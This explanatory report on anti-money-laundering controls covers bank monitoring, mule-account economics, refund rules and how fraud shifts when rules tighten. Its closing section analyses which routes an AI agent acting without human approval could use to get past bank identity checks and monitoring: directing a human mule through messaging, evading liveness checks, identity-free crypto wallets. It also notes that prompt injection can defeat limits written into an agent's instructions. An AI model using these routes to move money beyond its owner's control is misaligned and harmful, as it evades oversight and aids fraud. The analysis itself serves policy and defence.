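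The controllers have also adapted. Greig reports that the FBI's October 2026 advisory describes North Koreans who win jobs and then pass the work to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, for a fraction of the salary. They pay Americans for a growing list of services, including appearing on camera, attending meetings and giving fingerprints. Some, unable to enter the United States themselves, have hired people there to intimidate employers at their premises or laptop hosts at their homes. The FBI did not say how often this happens.

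## Transaction monitoring, freezing and recovery

Banks closed some of the North Korean workers' accounts that had passed identity checks, so the banks must have noticed something later. Transaction monitoring has to catch the mules, rented accounts and front companies that onboarding lets in. How well it limits a hidden controller depends on how many of those accounts it finds and how much money has left them by then.

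### From an alert to a report

Alerts come from employees who notice something odd, from police inquiries and from software. The simplest software applies fixed rules, such as flagging a dormant account that suddenly receives a large sum and sends a similar sum on. The FCA found that fixed rules are cheap and easy to run, but they often raise false alarms, and fraudsters change their methods to get around them. Machine-learning models adapt better, but they need a record of how a customer normally behaves, which a new account does not have. At some firms, analysts were unsure what had triggered the model's alerts, so they had to do long, general reviews.

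An analyst investigates the alert and passes the findings to someone with the authority to file a suspicious activity report. American banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to believe that laundering took place, but they don't have to confirm the underlying crime. *Dirty Money*, a study by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues of how banks' incentives affect their reporting, quotes the examiners' manual, which calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". The study also cites a survey in which 17 large American banks received 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports. About 4% of the reports drew a response from law enforcement, or roughly one for every 600 alerts.

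Filing a report does not stop payments. In the same survey, nearly 30% of reports were associated with an account closure, so in most cases the account apparently stayed open. Investigators sometimes ask for an account to stay open so they can watch where the money goes.

Delays can occur at every stage. The FCA found that some firms took too long to change their rules after spotting a new mule pattern, and some were slow to respond when another bank told them they had received stolen money. An American bank has 30 days to file a report after it first detects the facts, and longer if it cannot name a suspect. At Lloyds, by contrast, more than half of the money leaving known mule accounts had gone within an hour.

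Firms sometimes report transactions years after they happen. In August 2025, FinCEN issued an advisory asking firms to look for Chinese money laundering networks. According to FinCEN's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement*, it then received more than 500 reports that used the advisory's key term, some describing transactions from as far back as December 2018.

The bank that sends a payment is also badly placed to stop it, because it cannot see what happens in the receiving account. Rust (2026) points out in *Follow the Money*, a paper for the Consumer Federation of America, that ordinary American bank transfers give the sending bank several days to ask for a reversal, while instant payments do not.

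### Why firms let some mules through

Suppose, for illustration, that a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 3,000 belong to mules. Its system catches 80% of the mules and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers. It flags 2,400 mules and 9,970 honest customers, so only about one flag in five is right. Most flags are wrong despite the system's low error rate because honest customers outnumber mules by more than 300 to one.

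The bank has also missed 600 mules. It could find more of them with a more sensitive setting, at a price. Suppose the new setting catches 95% of mules but flags 3% of honest customers:

| | Original setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mules flagged | 2,400 | 2,850 |
| Mules missed | 600 | 150 |
| Honest customers flagged | 9,970 | 29,910 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 9% |

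The change catches 450 more mules and flags 19,940 more honest customers, or about 44 for each extra mule. The bank has to pay staff to review them all, and some customers will leave if it blocks their payments during the review. A manager may reasonably keep the original setting, even though it misses one mule in five.

Rarer kinds of misuse are harder to find. If the bank had 300 mules instead of 3,000, the original setting would flag 240 of them along with 9,997 honest customers, so only about one in 43 flagged customers would be a mule.

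The example overstates the bank's success in one way, because it counts a mule as caught even if the bank flagged the account after the money had gone. In the survey of 17 banks, only 4% of alerts ended in a report, which suggests that real alerts are less accurate than those in the example. But one customer can set off many alerts, and a bank may drop an alert about a real mule, so the 4% is not directly comparable with the example's figure.

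### Customers flagged by mistake

A wrong flag can seriously harm an honest customer. Tucker, in *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, describes Alida, a retiree in Maryland whose card stopped working while she was buying groceries. Someone had paid a suspicious $10,000 cheque into her account, and the bank told her it was closing the account. "They said, 'Lady, you're a criminal,'" she recalled.

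She had only a few dollars in the account, but she could no longer receive her Social Security payments. No other bank in Maryland would take her, so for a month she borrowed from her daughters. Her lawyers concluded that she was a victim of identity theft and, over 16 months, persuaded the bank to withdraw its report and remove her name from the records of two agencies that track fraud. The bank never explained what it had done, and her lawyer expects the episode to affect her for the rest of her life, since her name may be on other lists.

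We can't tell from one case how often this happens. The best evidence of large-scale harm is Thailand's blacklist policy, which froze thousands of people's accounts by mistake. Banks also turn away whole groups of customers because checking them individually costs too much. Peter Reuter, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, gives the hypothetical example of a bank that closes the account of a Russian student in America who receives money from home, because closing it is easier. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) summarises research by George Pavlidis, who found that banks and regulators also put burdensome requirements on non-profits.

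### What a bank gains by looking harder

Gao and colleagues studied whether a bank's finances affect how strictly it reports suspicious activity. To rule out the influence of local crime, they used the shale gas boom, which brought unexpected deposits to banks in the drilling areas. More shale growth led to fewer suspicious activity reports in the counties where those banks had branches in other states.

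Gao and colleagues conclude that banks with plenty of deposits file fewer reports because their stricter policies keep criminals away, not because they have become careless about reporting. In the model, a bank that is short of profit chooses a lax policy, criminals learn of it and move their accounts there, and the bank then files more reports because it has many more suspicious customers. A bank with plenty of deposits has less need of risky business, so it can be strict.

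Other results in the study fit this explanation. Counties where a few banks held most of the deposits, and so faced less competition, had fewer reports. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration was associated with roughly 11% to 16% fewer reports. Banks that filed more reports were also more likely to incur penalties later, which would be odd if they filed more because they were more cautious. But nobody can observe how much laundering goes on in a county. Gao and colleagues had to infer it from a statistical model and from reports by casinos and money transmitters, so the shale result is better supported than the explanation for it.

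Their study implies that the number of reports is a poor measure of vigilance, because a large number can come from a strict bank or from a lax one that has attracted criminals. Fear of fines can also increase the number. An economic model by Takáts (2011) shows that banks facing heavy penalties for failing to report will flood the authorities with low-value reports, which economists call "crying wolf". Bank compliance officers also have a derogatory name for such reports, according to *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025).

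Jensen and colleagues compared reports and convictions across the European Union. Reports per head rose by almost 240% on average between 2006 and 2014. Countries with more reports had more convictions, though convictions rose less than proportionally. But once the analysis allowed for a trend common to all countries, the link within each country was no longer statistically significant. Convictions are rare, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and its data are over a decade old.

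Some banks have done far too little monitoring for years without much consequence. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. It had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years, though The Regulatory Review notes that its programme had remained adequate on paper. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), which summarises research by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, reports that regulators have fined virtually every large American and West European bank over money laundering. The effect of these fines on the banks' share prices, if any, has been slightly positive.

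Rust describes a similar problem in partnerships between banks and financial technology companies. Marketing staff want fewer questions on the application form because each one puts some applicants off. A company can also avoid a cautious bank by choosing a different partner. Evolve, a bank in such partnerships, allowed applicants with foreign internet addresses to open scores of accounts using a single address in Wyoming.

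Tougher enforcement affects banks partly by changing which of them get the business. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) found in *Weight of Compliance* that it raised costs most for small American banks, which shrank in the counties most exposed to laundering while large banks grew. This shift may not improve reporting, since Gao and colleagues found that low profits were linked to high numbers of reports mainly among the largest banks.

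### What investigators do with the reports

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). IRS criminal investigators found at least one report of some kind on the main subject in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but only 11.7% of their cases began with a report. Both percentages include reports of large cash transactions. Investigators seem to use the reports mostly to learn more about known suspects, and less often to find new ones.

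At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to suspicious activity reports ranged from 15% for international terrorism to 48% for a programme aimed at organised drug trafficking. Across the five programmes that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 reports named an FBI subject, or roughly 0.4% of a year's total. Some of the other reports are still useful, because other agencies also use them and a report that goes unread this year may help later. But the figures suggest that investigators never contact most reported customers.

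Each bank sees only its own part of a chain of payments, a basic weakness in the system that firms can get around by sharing information. American law allows this in two ways. Under the first, investigators can send the names of suspects to thousands of financial firms at once through FinCEN. In fiscal 2025, their requests covered 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. Once investigators have a name, this makes it much easier to trace a suspect who has spread money across many banks.

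The second lets firms share suspicions directly with one another. More than 7,200 firms have registered, but only about 65,000 reports, a little over 1% of the total, referred to such sharing. In Britain, the FCA found that shared systems let firms follow money from one bank to the next and identify more mule accounts, but that some firms did not belong to the same sharing schemes.

FinCEN's August 2025 analysis, *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, shows how much suspicious activity firms can report while laundering continues. These networks take cash from drug cartels and other criminals in the United States, then sell the dollars to Chinese citizens who want to move more money abroad than their government allows. FinCEN searched for reports that involved Chinese passport holders and contained certain keywords, then removed false matches, partly by hand. The remaining 137,153 reports, filed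 from 2020 to 2024, described about $312 billion of suspicious activity.

FinCEN warns that the reports may count attempted payments, legal payments, and transfers in both directions, so the total is not an estimate of laundered money. It also leaves out anything that firms failed to notice. The average report covered $2.3 million and the median about $86,000, so a minority of very large reports account for most of the total.

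About 20,000 of the reports concerned people described as Chinese students. FinCEN believes some of them lend their accounts to the networks for a fee, which gives them a reason to open accounts at several banks. Firms filed 34 reports on one student and his company, covering more than $168 million. Between 2015 and 2024, twelve firms filed 34 reports on another person, listed in some as a student. Casinos filed 85 of the 87 reports on a third person from 2010 to 2024.

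These three cases show that a customer can keep moving money through regulated firms for a decade or more after the first report. FinCEN doesn't say whether anyone investigated the three people, and they may have committed no crime. Investigators may also have asked firms to keep some accounts open.

### How much criminal money the authorities intercept

Most published estimates of the share of criminal money that authorities intercept are below 2%. The lowest is from Ronald Pol, a critic of the current rules. His *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018) proposed using the proportion of criminal funds that authorities seize or forfeit as a stopgap measure of whether the rules work. His *Anti-money laundering* (2020) put the rules' impact on criminal finances at less than 0.1% and compliance costs at more than a hundred times the money recovered. The website interest.co.nz cites similar measures from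 the United Nations and from Europol, the European Union's police agency, and ifa's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* quotes a higher Europol estimate.

| Estimate | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% | Pol, 2020 | Impact of the rules on criminal finances |
| 0.2% | United Nations, 2011 | Criminal funds intercepted worldwide |
| 1.1% | Europol, 2016 | Criminal profits confiscated in Europe |
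| About 2% | Europol, via ifa | Criminal proceeds confiscated |
| Less than 5% | Nazzari and Reuter, via Tucker | Criminal money recouped |

Each estimate divides the money that authorities took from criminals by a guess at how much criminals made, and the guess is the main weakness. The United Nations estimates that between $800 billion and $2 trillion is laundered each year, and an error as large as that range in the guess could turn 2% into 0.8%. Pol's abstract, as quoted in Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021), describes the data as poorly validated. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering*, adds that governments have never clearly said whether they aim to reduce laundering or the crimes behind it.

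The rates therefore don't measure the chance that a bank will stop a given payment. They include cash that never entered an account, and police can seize cars and houses without help from a bank's software. A somewhat closer measure is FinCEN's estimate, reported by Rust, that reports of elder financial exploitation in 2017 amounted to less than 2% of actual incidents. That figure covers one type of crime, and it counts reports, few of which will have stopped a payment.

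Defenders of the rules argue that interception is the wrong thing to measure. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) says that the rules work mainly by forcing criminals into expensive detours. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) agrees that the interception figures miss any deterrent effect, and looks for one by comparing countries under FATF review with countries that were not. FATF reviews each country about once a decade on a schedule fixed in advance, and countries make most of their improvements around the review.

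Countries detected 31% more money laundering cases after a review, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not change measurably over the next four years. Fracassi and colleagues caution that they may have missed a real effect, because the crime data are noisy and better policing can raise recorded crime while actual crime falls.

Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the wider evidence and found no sign that laundering has declined or become harder or more expensive. However, they credit the system with helping police build cases against criminal enterprises. Interception rates are low, but a report that arrives after the money has gone can still help convict someone.

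### What firms freeze and who repays the victims

Authorities can recover a good share of the money when someone reports the theft quickly. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program asks foreign counterparts to freeze stolen money that has gone abroad. In fiscal year 2025, it received 392 referrals covering $362.6 million. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million, about half, and victims got back $95.5 million, a little over a quarter of the amount referred.

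These results are much better than the interception rates in the table, but the cases are unusual. The average referral was for more than $900,000, and in each case somebody had noticed the theft and told the authorities. Criminal money that no victim reports, such as the proceeds of drug sales or a laptop farm's wages, would not normally reach the programme. Even in the cases that were referred, half of the money could not be secured.

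Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending an instant bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. Previously the receiving firm had much less to lose from a mule account, since the stolen money belonged to another bank's customer. American receiving banks are still in that position. Rust notes that the federal law on electronic transfers exempts them from liability for scams and does not protect customers who authorised the payment themselves.

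The British rule should make receiving firms look harder for mules, because each one they miss can now cost them money. This may partly explain the rise in recorded muling in early 2026. The rule also gives firms a reason to tolerate more false alarms, so more customers could end up in Alida's position.

When two firms reimburse a victim after the stolen money has left the mule's account, the controller still has that money. The number of reimbursed victims is therefore a poor measure of how well banks stop controllers from spending stolen money, unless the prospect of having to reimburse victims has led banks to freeze it sooner.

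## What an account costs a criminal, and what stricter rules change

Closing a mule's account after the stolen money has left doesn't help the victim, but the criminal who controlled it needs another account before stealing again. The best argument for controls that stop few payments is that they might still make replacement accounts expensive, or so scarce that they limit how much money anyone can move. If so, criminals should pay more for accounts where checks are strict, and crime should fall when a rule tightens, unless it moves elsewhere.

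### The price of a phone code

The most systematic price data are for a much simpler check than a bank's. Most online platforms text a code to anyone opening an account, to confirm that a human is setting it up. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

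The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the phone codes used to verify fake accounts. In the year to July 2025, a code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. Japan's rules evidently haven't ended the trade, but 10,000 fake accounts would cost about $49,000 with Japanese numbers and $1,000 with British ones.

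These are sellers' listed prices, and some of the goods are unreliable. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A comparison between countries also can't separate the effect of ID rules from the effect of SIM card prices.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists online banks and crypto exchanges among the services for which sellers offer codes. But a code gets an applicant past only one step. A bank will usually want a document and perhaps a face scan as well, so a British bank account would cost a criminal more than the ten cents charged for a code.

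The index is more useful for showing when a national rule has an effect. Russia recently banned registering accounts on someone else's behalf, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended sales of Russian numbers but still sold numbers from other countries. A foreign number works just as well for a fake Facebook account, since readers can't see where the account was registered. Telegram and WhatsApp can reveal the number, so a foreign one may give the user away. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Stricter rules in one country therefore raise costs mainly for people who need an account from that country.

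### What people pay for a bank account

Nobody seems to publish a similar index for bank accounts, and most of the available figures come from police. Singapore Police Force's *Nine Men Arrested For Their Suspected Involvement In Money Mule Activities* (2023) gives an alleged price of up to 600 Singapore dollars per account, or about US$450. A month earlier, Singapore Police Force's *Three Persons To Be Charged For Suspected Involvement In Money Mule Activities* (2023) gave a maximum of 2,500 Singapore dollars. Free Malaysia Today's *Scam syndicates paying RM500 for each mule account* (2023) puts the Malaysian price at 500 ringgit, a little over US$100. An account with a real, verified holder therefore costs hundreds of dollars, compared with cents for a phone code.

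A high price doesn't necessarily indicate a strict bank, though. A recruiter quoted in The Star's *Money mule hiring spree goes digital* (2023) said that accounts at stricter banks were worth less to him. His example was a bank that made customers wait at least 12 hours before paying a new recipient. That delay would make an account useless to most of the mules at Lloyds, where more than half the money left within an hour. Strict rules on phone numbers raise the price of codes by making them scarcer, whereas strict monitoring lowers the price of an account by making it less useful. A low rent could therefore mean either that accounts are easy to open or that they are of little use to criminals.

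### Why mules might set the ceiling on theft

In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made the best-known argument that accounts are the bottleneck. They started from an American rule that makes banks refund customers all but a small sum of the money a thief has moved electronically.

Banks refund customers whose money is stolen with a password, so it must be hard for a thief with a stolen password to make payments that can't be traced or reversed. If it were easy, any dishonest customer could send their own savings somewhere untraceable, claim that a thief had done it, and collect a refund. Banks couldn't afford to offer refunds on those terms. A stolen password does let a thief make payments that the bank can trace and reverse.

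The thief therefore needs a mule, who receives the reversible payment and sends on an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer signed for in person. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives an example in which a thief moves $9,000 from a victim to a mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule, leaving the thief with $8,100 and the mule with a loss of the same amount. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

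If this explanation is right, the total that thieves can steal depends on how many mules they can find and how much each can forward, and hardly at all on how many passwords they have. Passwords were plentiful. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days saw it collect 8,310 sets of bank login details, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Cisco estimated in 2010 that the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity might be 10,000 to one. People selling passwords asked for at most about 5% of the balance in the account, which would make no sense if emptying the account were easy.

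Thieves' choice of targets also suggests that they look for accounts that are easy to get money out of. In 2007 about 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, a service for sending money to strangers. America's four largest investment firms together held more than $4 trillion but attracted less than 1% of attacks. One of them, Fidelity, protected its customers with only a username and password, but getting money out of a savings account was harder.

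Florêncio and Herley point out that a thief could open accounts under false names instead of recruiting mules, and that forged papers would sometimes work. But each forgery takes effort and risk, and banks soon freeze an account that receives stolen money. If an account survives five transfers, a thief needs a new one for every five victims, so even unreliable identity checks slow the thief down.

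They concluded that a modest fall in password theft would not reduce fraud, and that the only effective remedy was to make mules harder to recruit.

### Whether mules are still scarce

Florêncio and Herley limited their claims to stolen passwords and American consumers, and much fraud now works differently. A victim tricked into sending an instant transfer has authorised it, and the payment is hard to reverse from the start, so the fraudster no longer needs a mule to make it irreversible. Fraudsters still need an account that isn't in their own name, so they now use mules mainly for concealment.

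The supply of accounts is also more elastic than the word "bottleneck" implies. Singapore's police arrested or investigated just over 1,000 suspected mules in 2019 and more than 7,800 in 2022, according to The Star. Better policing may explain some of the increase. The millions of flagged accounts in India and Thailand are stronger evidence against a shortage. A central bank official quoted in Bangkok Post's *Scam losses topped B60bn in last two years* estimated that there were about five mule accounts per fraud case, which would be unlikely if fraudsters were short of accounts.

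The yield per mule has changed less. In 2010 the journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the thieves. The Irish Times' *More than €44m laundered through money mule accounts in three years* reports similar figures from Irish banks, with almost 9,000 cases up to June 2024, typically involving €5,000 to €10,000 each. The overall average is about €4,900, so many cases must have involved smaller sums. If accounts are plentiful but each moves only a few thousand euros before it is used up, a controller is limited by how fast they can replace them.

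### Moving €1 million

The Irish figures allow a rough estimate of this cost. Recruiters usually offered mules a few hundred euros, so the estimate assumes €300 each. The last row of the table also assumes, for illustration, that each mule independently has a 1% chance of leading the police to the controller.

| | €10,000 per case | €5,000 per case |
|---|---|---|
| Cases needed to move €1 million | 100 | 200 |
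| Mules' fees at €300 each | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| Fees as a share of the money | 3% | 6% |
| Chance that at least one mule leads to the controller | 63% | 87% |

The fees are small for a criminal with €1 million. They don't include the recruiters' share. The recruiter in Singapore said he took more than he paid the mules, which would at least double the cost. Even losing 12% would be tolerable for someone who stole the money.

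The people involved are a much larger burden. Somebody has to find, persuade and manage 100 to 200 account holders, unless software can take over some of that work. Each account holder has a name and a bank record that investigators can find, and each might keep the money, confess to a parent or panic. If the money passes through two accounts, the number of account holders doubles.

It is less certain how much danger that brings the controller, because the 1% is a guess and mules who know only a contact on a messaging app may have nothing to tell the police. Mules haven't always faced much risk either. According to Singapore Police Force's *CDSA CMA Bill Amendments Overview Infographics*, police investigated more than 19,000 mules from 2020 to 2022, but only 236 cases, about one in 80, led to prosecution. Prosecutors had struggled to prove that mules meant to help criminals. In 2023 Singapore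 made it an offence to launder money rashly or negligently, so ignoring obvious warning signs became enough for a conviction.

The estimate also applies only to personal accounts. In the North Korean case described earlier, two Americans with a few shell companies received millions of dollars in wages. A controller with a plausible company needs far fewer people, at least until the bank notices that the company does no business.

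Irish banks have since reported about half as much money laundered through mule accounts as the earlier yearly average of nearly €15 million, according to the Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026). The total covers only what the banks found, so the drop could reflect fewer mules, smaller sums or weaker detection. Recruiters may still be active, since almost half of young adults say someone has approached them.

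### What Britain's refund rule changed

The best evidence on a tightened rule comes from Britain, which has required payment firms to refund scam victims since October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned an evaluation of its first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The value of scams sent through Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of small payments. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* says that the number of scams fell "by nearly 35,000", but that appears to be the new monthly figure rather than the size of the drop.

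The firms that had been receiving the most fraud improved the most. Before the rule, the worst firms took in 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as the best. The five worst then cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five best cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway, but luck seems unlikely to explain a fall of more than half at all five. The rule made firms pay half of each refund but did not require different identity checks, and they responded mainly by monitoring customers and payments better. They evidently could have prevented some of the earlier fraud but chose not to.

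Some of the fraud probably moved. Losses to scams paid into foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover, were fairly steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net reduction in fraud was £34 million, less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spent on complying. Scam payments to crypto exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, and Frontier's total already includes many of those payments.

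Frontier can't determine how much of either increase the rule caused, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Frontier considers its estimate of the benefit conservative, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

### Where the money goes when a rule tightens

Vietnam introduced biometric checks for individual bank customers in July 2024. Fraud and theft cases involving individuals have since fallen by 59%, and the number of accounts receiving illicit money by 52%, according to Vietnam News Agency. But within six months, central bank officials said fraudsters had switched to accounts in the names of fake or inactive companies, according to Vietstock's *Mandatory biometric verifications to be expanded* (2024). A count of cases involving individuals would miss some of the fraud that uses company accounts. The central bank has since verified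 the records of 1.2 million organisational accounts as well.

Thailand had a similar experience with companies. Bangkok Post's *'Mule' accounts proliferate* describes criminals who set up or buy companies solely to open bank accounts, which one official source called the most alarming development. After a further crackdown, officials said corporate mule accounts had fallen by 88.4% and personal ones by 76.9%. Those figures come from FastBull, a trade site, and it isn't clear how the officials counted. If the figures are right, criminals' move to companies did not make up for the accounts they lost.

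Thai criminals have also found smaller gaps. The authorities identified more than 6,500 mule accounts among 12- to 18-year-olds, far fewer than the 3.3 million accounts Thailand had frozen, and Thairath's *Crackdown on Mule Accounts* (2026) reports plans to limit that age group to 10,000 baht (about $300) a day. An official at Thailand's securities regulator has also warned that criminals increasingly use other people's crypto accounts.

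Displacement can also cross borders. *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026) summarises a report by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks. The report found that people defrauding Indians used to send the money to accounts abroad, but that crackdowns on scam centres in Southeast Asia have pushed them towards accounts in India.

Chinese authorities began a campaign against illicit use of bank cards in October 2020. Criminal groups worked with underground banks to disguise stolen money as payment for goods, according to Caixin Global's *Small Businesses Face Frozen Bank Accounts in Crackdown on Telecom Fraud* (2021). Police froze the bank cards of hundreds of exporters in the trading city of Yiwu, who complained that they could not access their clients' payments. More recently, scammers have used delivery services to move cash and gold, which Caixin Global's *Digital Scammers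 Find Analog Opportunity Exploiting Delivery Rules* (2025) links to tighter controls on electronic payments. Losses have reached hundreds of millions of yuan since late 2023.

Scammers in Singapore have also begun taking gold, although scams there have declined overall. Reported scam cases fell by 27.6% in 2025 and losses by 17.9%, according to Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026) reports that both fell again in the first half of 2026. In 2025, though, losses to scammers posing as officials rose by about 60%, to 242.9 million Singapore dollars. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) describes a new trend of victims handing over gold bars. Taking gold lets these scammers avoid the bank's monitoring of the receiving account, but they have to send somebody to collect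 it, and the police can be waiting for that person.

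## Which of these routes are open to AI agents

No bank would knowingly accept an AI agent as a customer. An agent acting without a human's approval would need what fraudsters use, either forged papers, somebody else's account, or a company with a real person's name on it. There is little public evidence on how well agents get past identity checks. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) points out that some evaluations test whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Creating a wallet involves no identity check, however. Beyond that, we can only infer which routes are open to agents from what each check requires and from the accounts and wallets that companies already sell for them.

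### What each check still needs a person for

Software can submit the details for a check that an identity exists, because the bank only compares typed information with records. Building up a synthetic identity doesn't require anyone to appear in person either, since it involves applying for credit, taking small loans and repaying them on time. But it takes money and a year or two, however fast the borrower works, and an agent would have to keep running all that time without its developer or host stopping it. If a lender pays for the Social Security Administration's matching service, an invented customer fails the check whether a person or a program filled in the form.

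An AI agent's lack of a body matters most when the bank checks that the applicant is the person named in the identity documents. A human thief with a forged licence can show their own face to the camera. An agent would have to either generate a face and beat the liveness check as well as the document check, or find a person to sit in front of the camera. A person is also needed to visit a branch, or to hold a genuine passport against a phone so that its chip can be read. If a bank insisted on one of these two checks, a person would have to take part in opening every account, but few banks can realistically turn away everybody who has no passport or lives far from a branch.

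An agent is at much less of a disadvantage when it controls an account that a person holds. The bank checks the account holder, who has a face and a passport, but not whoever sends the holder instructions. Many money mules know their controller only as a contact on a messaging app, and software can write those messages. North Korea's remote workers depended on American helpers in much the same way, although no American bank could lawfully have served their government.

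Some of the fraudsters' methods would still be hard for an AI agent to copy. In response to Thailand's rule, some gangs confined account holders for their face scans, which takes buildings and guards. An agent would have to hire the guards or keep the account holder willing to do the scans.

Getting past transaction monitoring doesn't require a body either, but it is unclear whether this would be easier or harder for software than for a person. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in an April 2026 note on agents and payments, argues that fraud models built on human habits become ineffective once software starts the payments. Anchorage Digital's *Agentic Banking*, a product page from an American crypto bank, says instead that fraud systems flag agents' payments as suspicious and block them. Both could be true. A program that makes hundreds of tiny purchases an hour looks strange next to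 a person, but one that receives a sum and sends most of it on looks like any other money mule.

### Accounts that an owner lets an agent use

Meow, an American financial technology company, announced in April 2026 that AI agents could open business bank accounts through its platform. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* said that banks' requirement for a human signature "just came off". Meow's launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), lists completing KYC among the things an agent can do.

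The company's own instructions describe a more limited process. *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent* (Arvanaghi, 2026) uses Anthropic's Claude as the agent. It asks for the company's details, reads its formation documents, fills in the application and lists anyone who owns 25% or more. The customer must then open one link to accept the legal agreements and another to complete an identity check, which may involve photographing an ID or taking a selfie. The agent submits the application only after the customer passes the check. Grasshopper Bank, an ordinary American bank, provides the account.

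The identity check is on the human applicant, as it would be if an assistant had filled in the form. Meow's press release accurately describes the agents as opening accounts "on behalf of users".

Once the account is open, several parties can stop a payment. By default the agent can only request a payment, which the owner approves or refuses. The owner also decides whether to allow wires and other transfers at all, and can cap spending by day and by transaction. Crawford writes both that owners can grant agents permission to move money and that owners stay "in the loop" for any movement of funds, so it isn't clear how far an owner can switch off approvals. Owners can also approve payments by text message or through Claude, which weakens the safeguard if they have given the same agent access to those messages. Meow hides account numbers from the model and moves sensitive actions out of the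 chat to a secure link.

Anchorage Digital has a similar plan for institutions. It launched its agent accounts in May 2026, and its product page still describes them as a beta. Each agent acts for a verified person or business, which can limit its spending, approve the parties it may pay and pause it remotely. The Block's *Anchorage CEO says AI agents need bank accounts for 'The Jetsons'-like future* (2026) reports that Anchorage's chief executive, Nathan McCauley, said in August that agents "need bank accounts" because they must be able to receive money as well as spend it.

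Anchorage Digital's *Who Banks the Agents?* states that an agent "cannot open an account, pass identity checks" or answer for its mistakes. The company sells a remedy for this problem and does not report testing the claim. The paper makes a better case for having the bank enforce spending limits on a separate account that contains only an "allowance", because those limits hold whatever the agent does. A limit written into the agent's instructions can fail if an attacker hides new instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection).

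An AI agent cannot lawfully hold a bank account, but it can lawfully direct one with the owner's permission. The owner's settings and attention then limit what the agent can do, but an identity check doesn't show whether the owner reads the approval requests. If a payment turns out to be criminal, though, investigators can start with a real customer who knows which agent was using the account, which is more than they usually get from a rented account.

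The law on who is responsible for an agent's payments is unsettled. The IMF notes that most payment rules expect each order to trace back to an instruction from the account holder, whereas an agent works from a broad mandate. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Fenwick, says it is not settled whether a consumer who gives an agent access to an account has thereby authorised its payments. It also says that companies that want to avoid licensing have a reason to build products that cannot stop a payment, because a platform that can pause or redirect customers' payments may need a money transmitter's licence in each state, while a tool without that power probably doesn't.

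### Wallets that need no identity

Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets, its wallets for AI agents, on February 11, 2026. Creating a wallet requires no identity check, and according to FinTech Weekly's *AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts*, the agent can then make payments without asking anyone.

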